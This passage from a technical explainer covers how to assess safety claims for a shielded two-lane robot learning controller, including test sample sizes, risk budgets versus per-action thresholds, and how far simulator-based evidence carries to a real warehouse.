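A robot can also fail a test even though it meets its limit. Under the interval shield, the two-lane robot makes 35 fast moves and falls in 6.8% of runs, which is below its limit of 10%. Completing 29 runs without a fall would show a risk below 10% at 95% confidence, but this robot would do so only 13% of the time. A more realistic test allows at most 38 falls in 500 runs and supports the same conclusion. The robot would pass it about 79% of the time.

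A new policy needs a new test, because a test result applies only to the policy that was running. In the wet-floor example, the risk of the same 35 fast moves ranged from 3.4% to 32.1%, depending only on when the agent made them. A new environment also changes the risk. The main advantage of a correct shield proof over a test is that it covers every policy as long as its model is right.

Fulton and Platzer cite two industry standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for airborne software, as reasons learned controllers need evidence of safety. The evaluations of the monitors described here all used simulated systems, so they don't show how such a monitor would fare in the certification of a real car or aircraft.

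### The two-lane robot, from claim to verdict

Suppose the operator claims that the shield keeps the robot "90% safe". They mean that the robot has at most a 10% chance of falling into the pit over 100 moves in this aisle, whatever policy it follows, both during and after training. The operator built the shield from data on 11,500 fast moves, 23 of which ended in falls, using a procedure with 95% confidence.

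| Premise | Status | What the assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The risk-budget rule limits total risk | Proved | A check that the program applies this rule and has no bypass |
| The chance of a fall per fast move is at most 0.003 | Tested, at 95% confidence | The raw log, the dates and the number of moves planned in advance |
| All fast-lane positions are equally risky | Assumed | Friction measurements along the lane, since 23 falls over 100 positions reveal little |
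| The slow lane cannot lead to the pit | Assumed | A physical reason, such as a barrier |
| The floor stays as it was during the tests | Assumed | Tests on wet and dry days, and a monitor with a planned response |

If the shield uses a threshold for each action instead of a risk budget, the assessor can reject the claim without looking at the data, because such shields do not bound total risk, as Heck and colleagues show. This one could let the robot fall in 18.1% of runs. The claim is supported for floors like the one tested if the shield uses a risk budget, there is a barrier beside the slow lane, and there is evidence that friction is the same along the fast lane. It doesn't extend to wet floors unless the tests included enough moves on them to bound the risk there separately.

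An end-to-end test would also check the assumed premises. The 500-run plan involves about 16,900 fast moves and 34 falls, more than the original data collection, and it covers only one policy. However, it would show whether the slow lane often leads to the pit, which fast-lane trials cannot do, however many are run.

If the 11,500 moves took place in a simulator, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulated floor. The claim about the warehouse then also depends on the real chance of a fall being at most 0.003 per fast move. If the real chance is 0.004, the 35 permitted fast moves lead to a fall in 13.1% of runs.

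1. *A comparison of frequent events.* The operator drives the same routes in the simulator and in the warehouse and compares sliding distances and changes of heading. A few hundred moves can expose a poor simulator. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a fall may depend on rare extreme slides that a few hundred moves don't contain.

2. *Real trials of the dangerous action, with a padded pit.* If the operator plans 998 fast moves and sees no fall, the chance of a fall is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. But a floor with a true chance of 0.002 would pass this test only 14% of the time. A test that such a floor would usually pass needs many thousands of moves, so the simulator saves little of the work.

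3. *A margin for the remaining difference.* If friction measurements justify the assumption that the real chance is at most twice the simulated bound, the engineer can build the shield for 0.006. It then permits 17 fast moves instead of 35.

The real trials can replace the simulated estimate, but the margin is only as reliable as the argument for the factor of two. If the operator can provide neither, the assessor should record that the 10% limit is proved for the simulator, with 95% confidence, and assumed for the warehouse.
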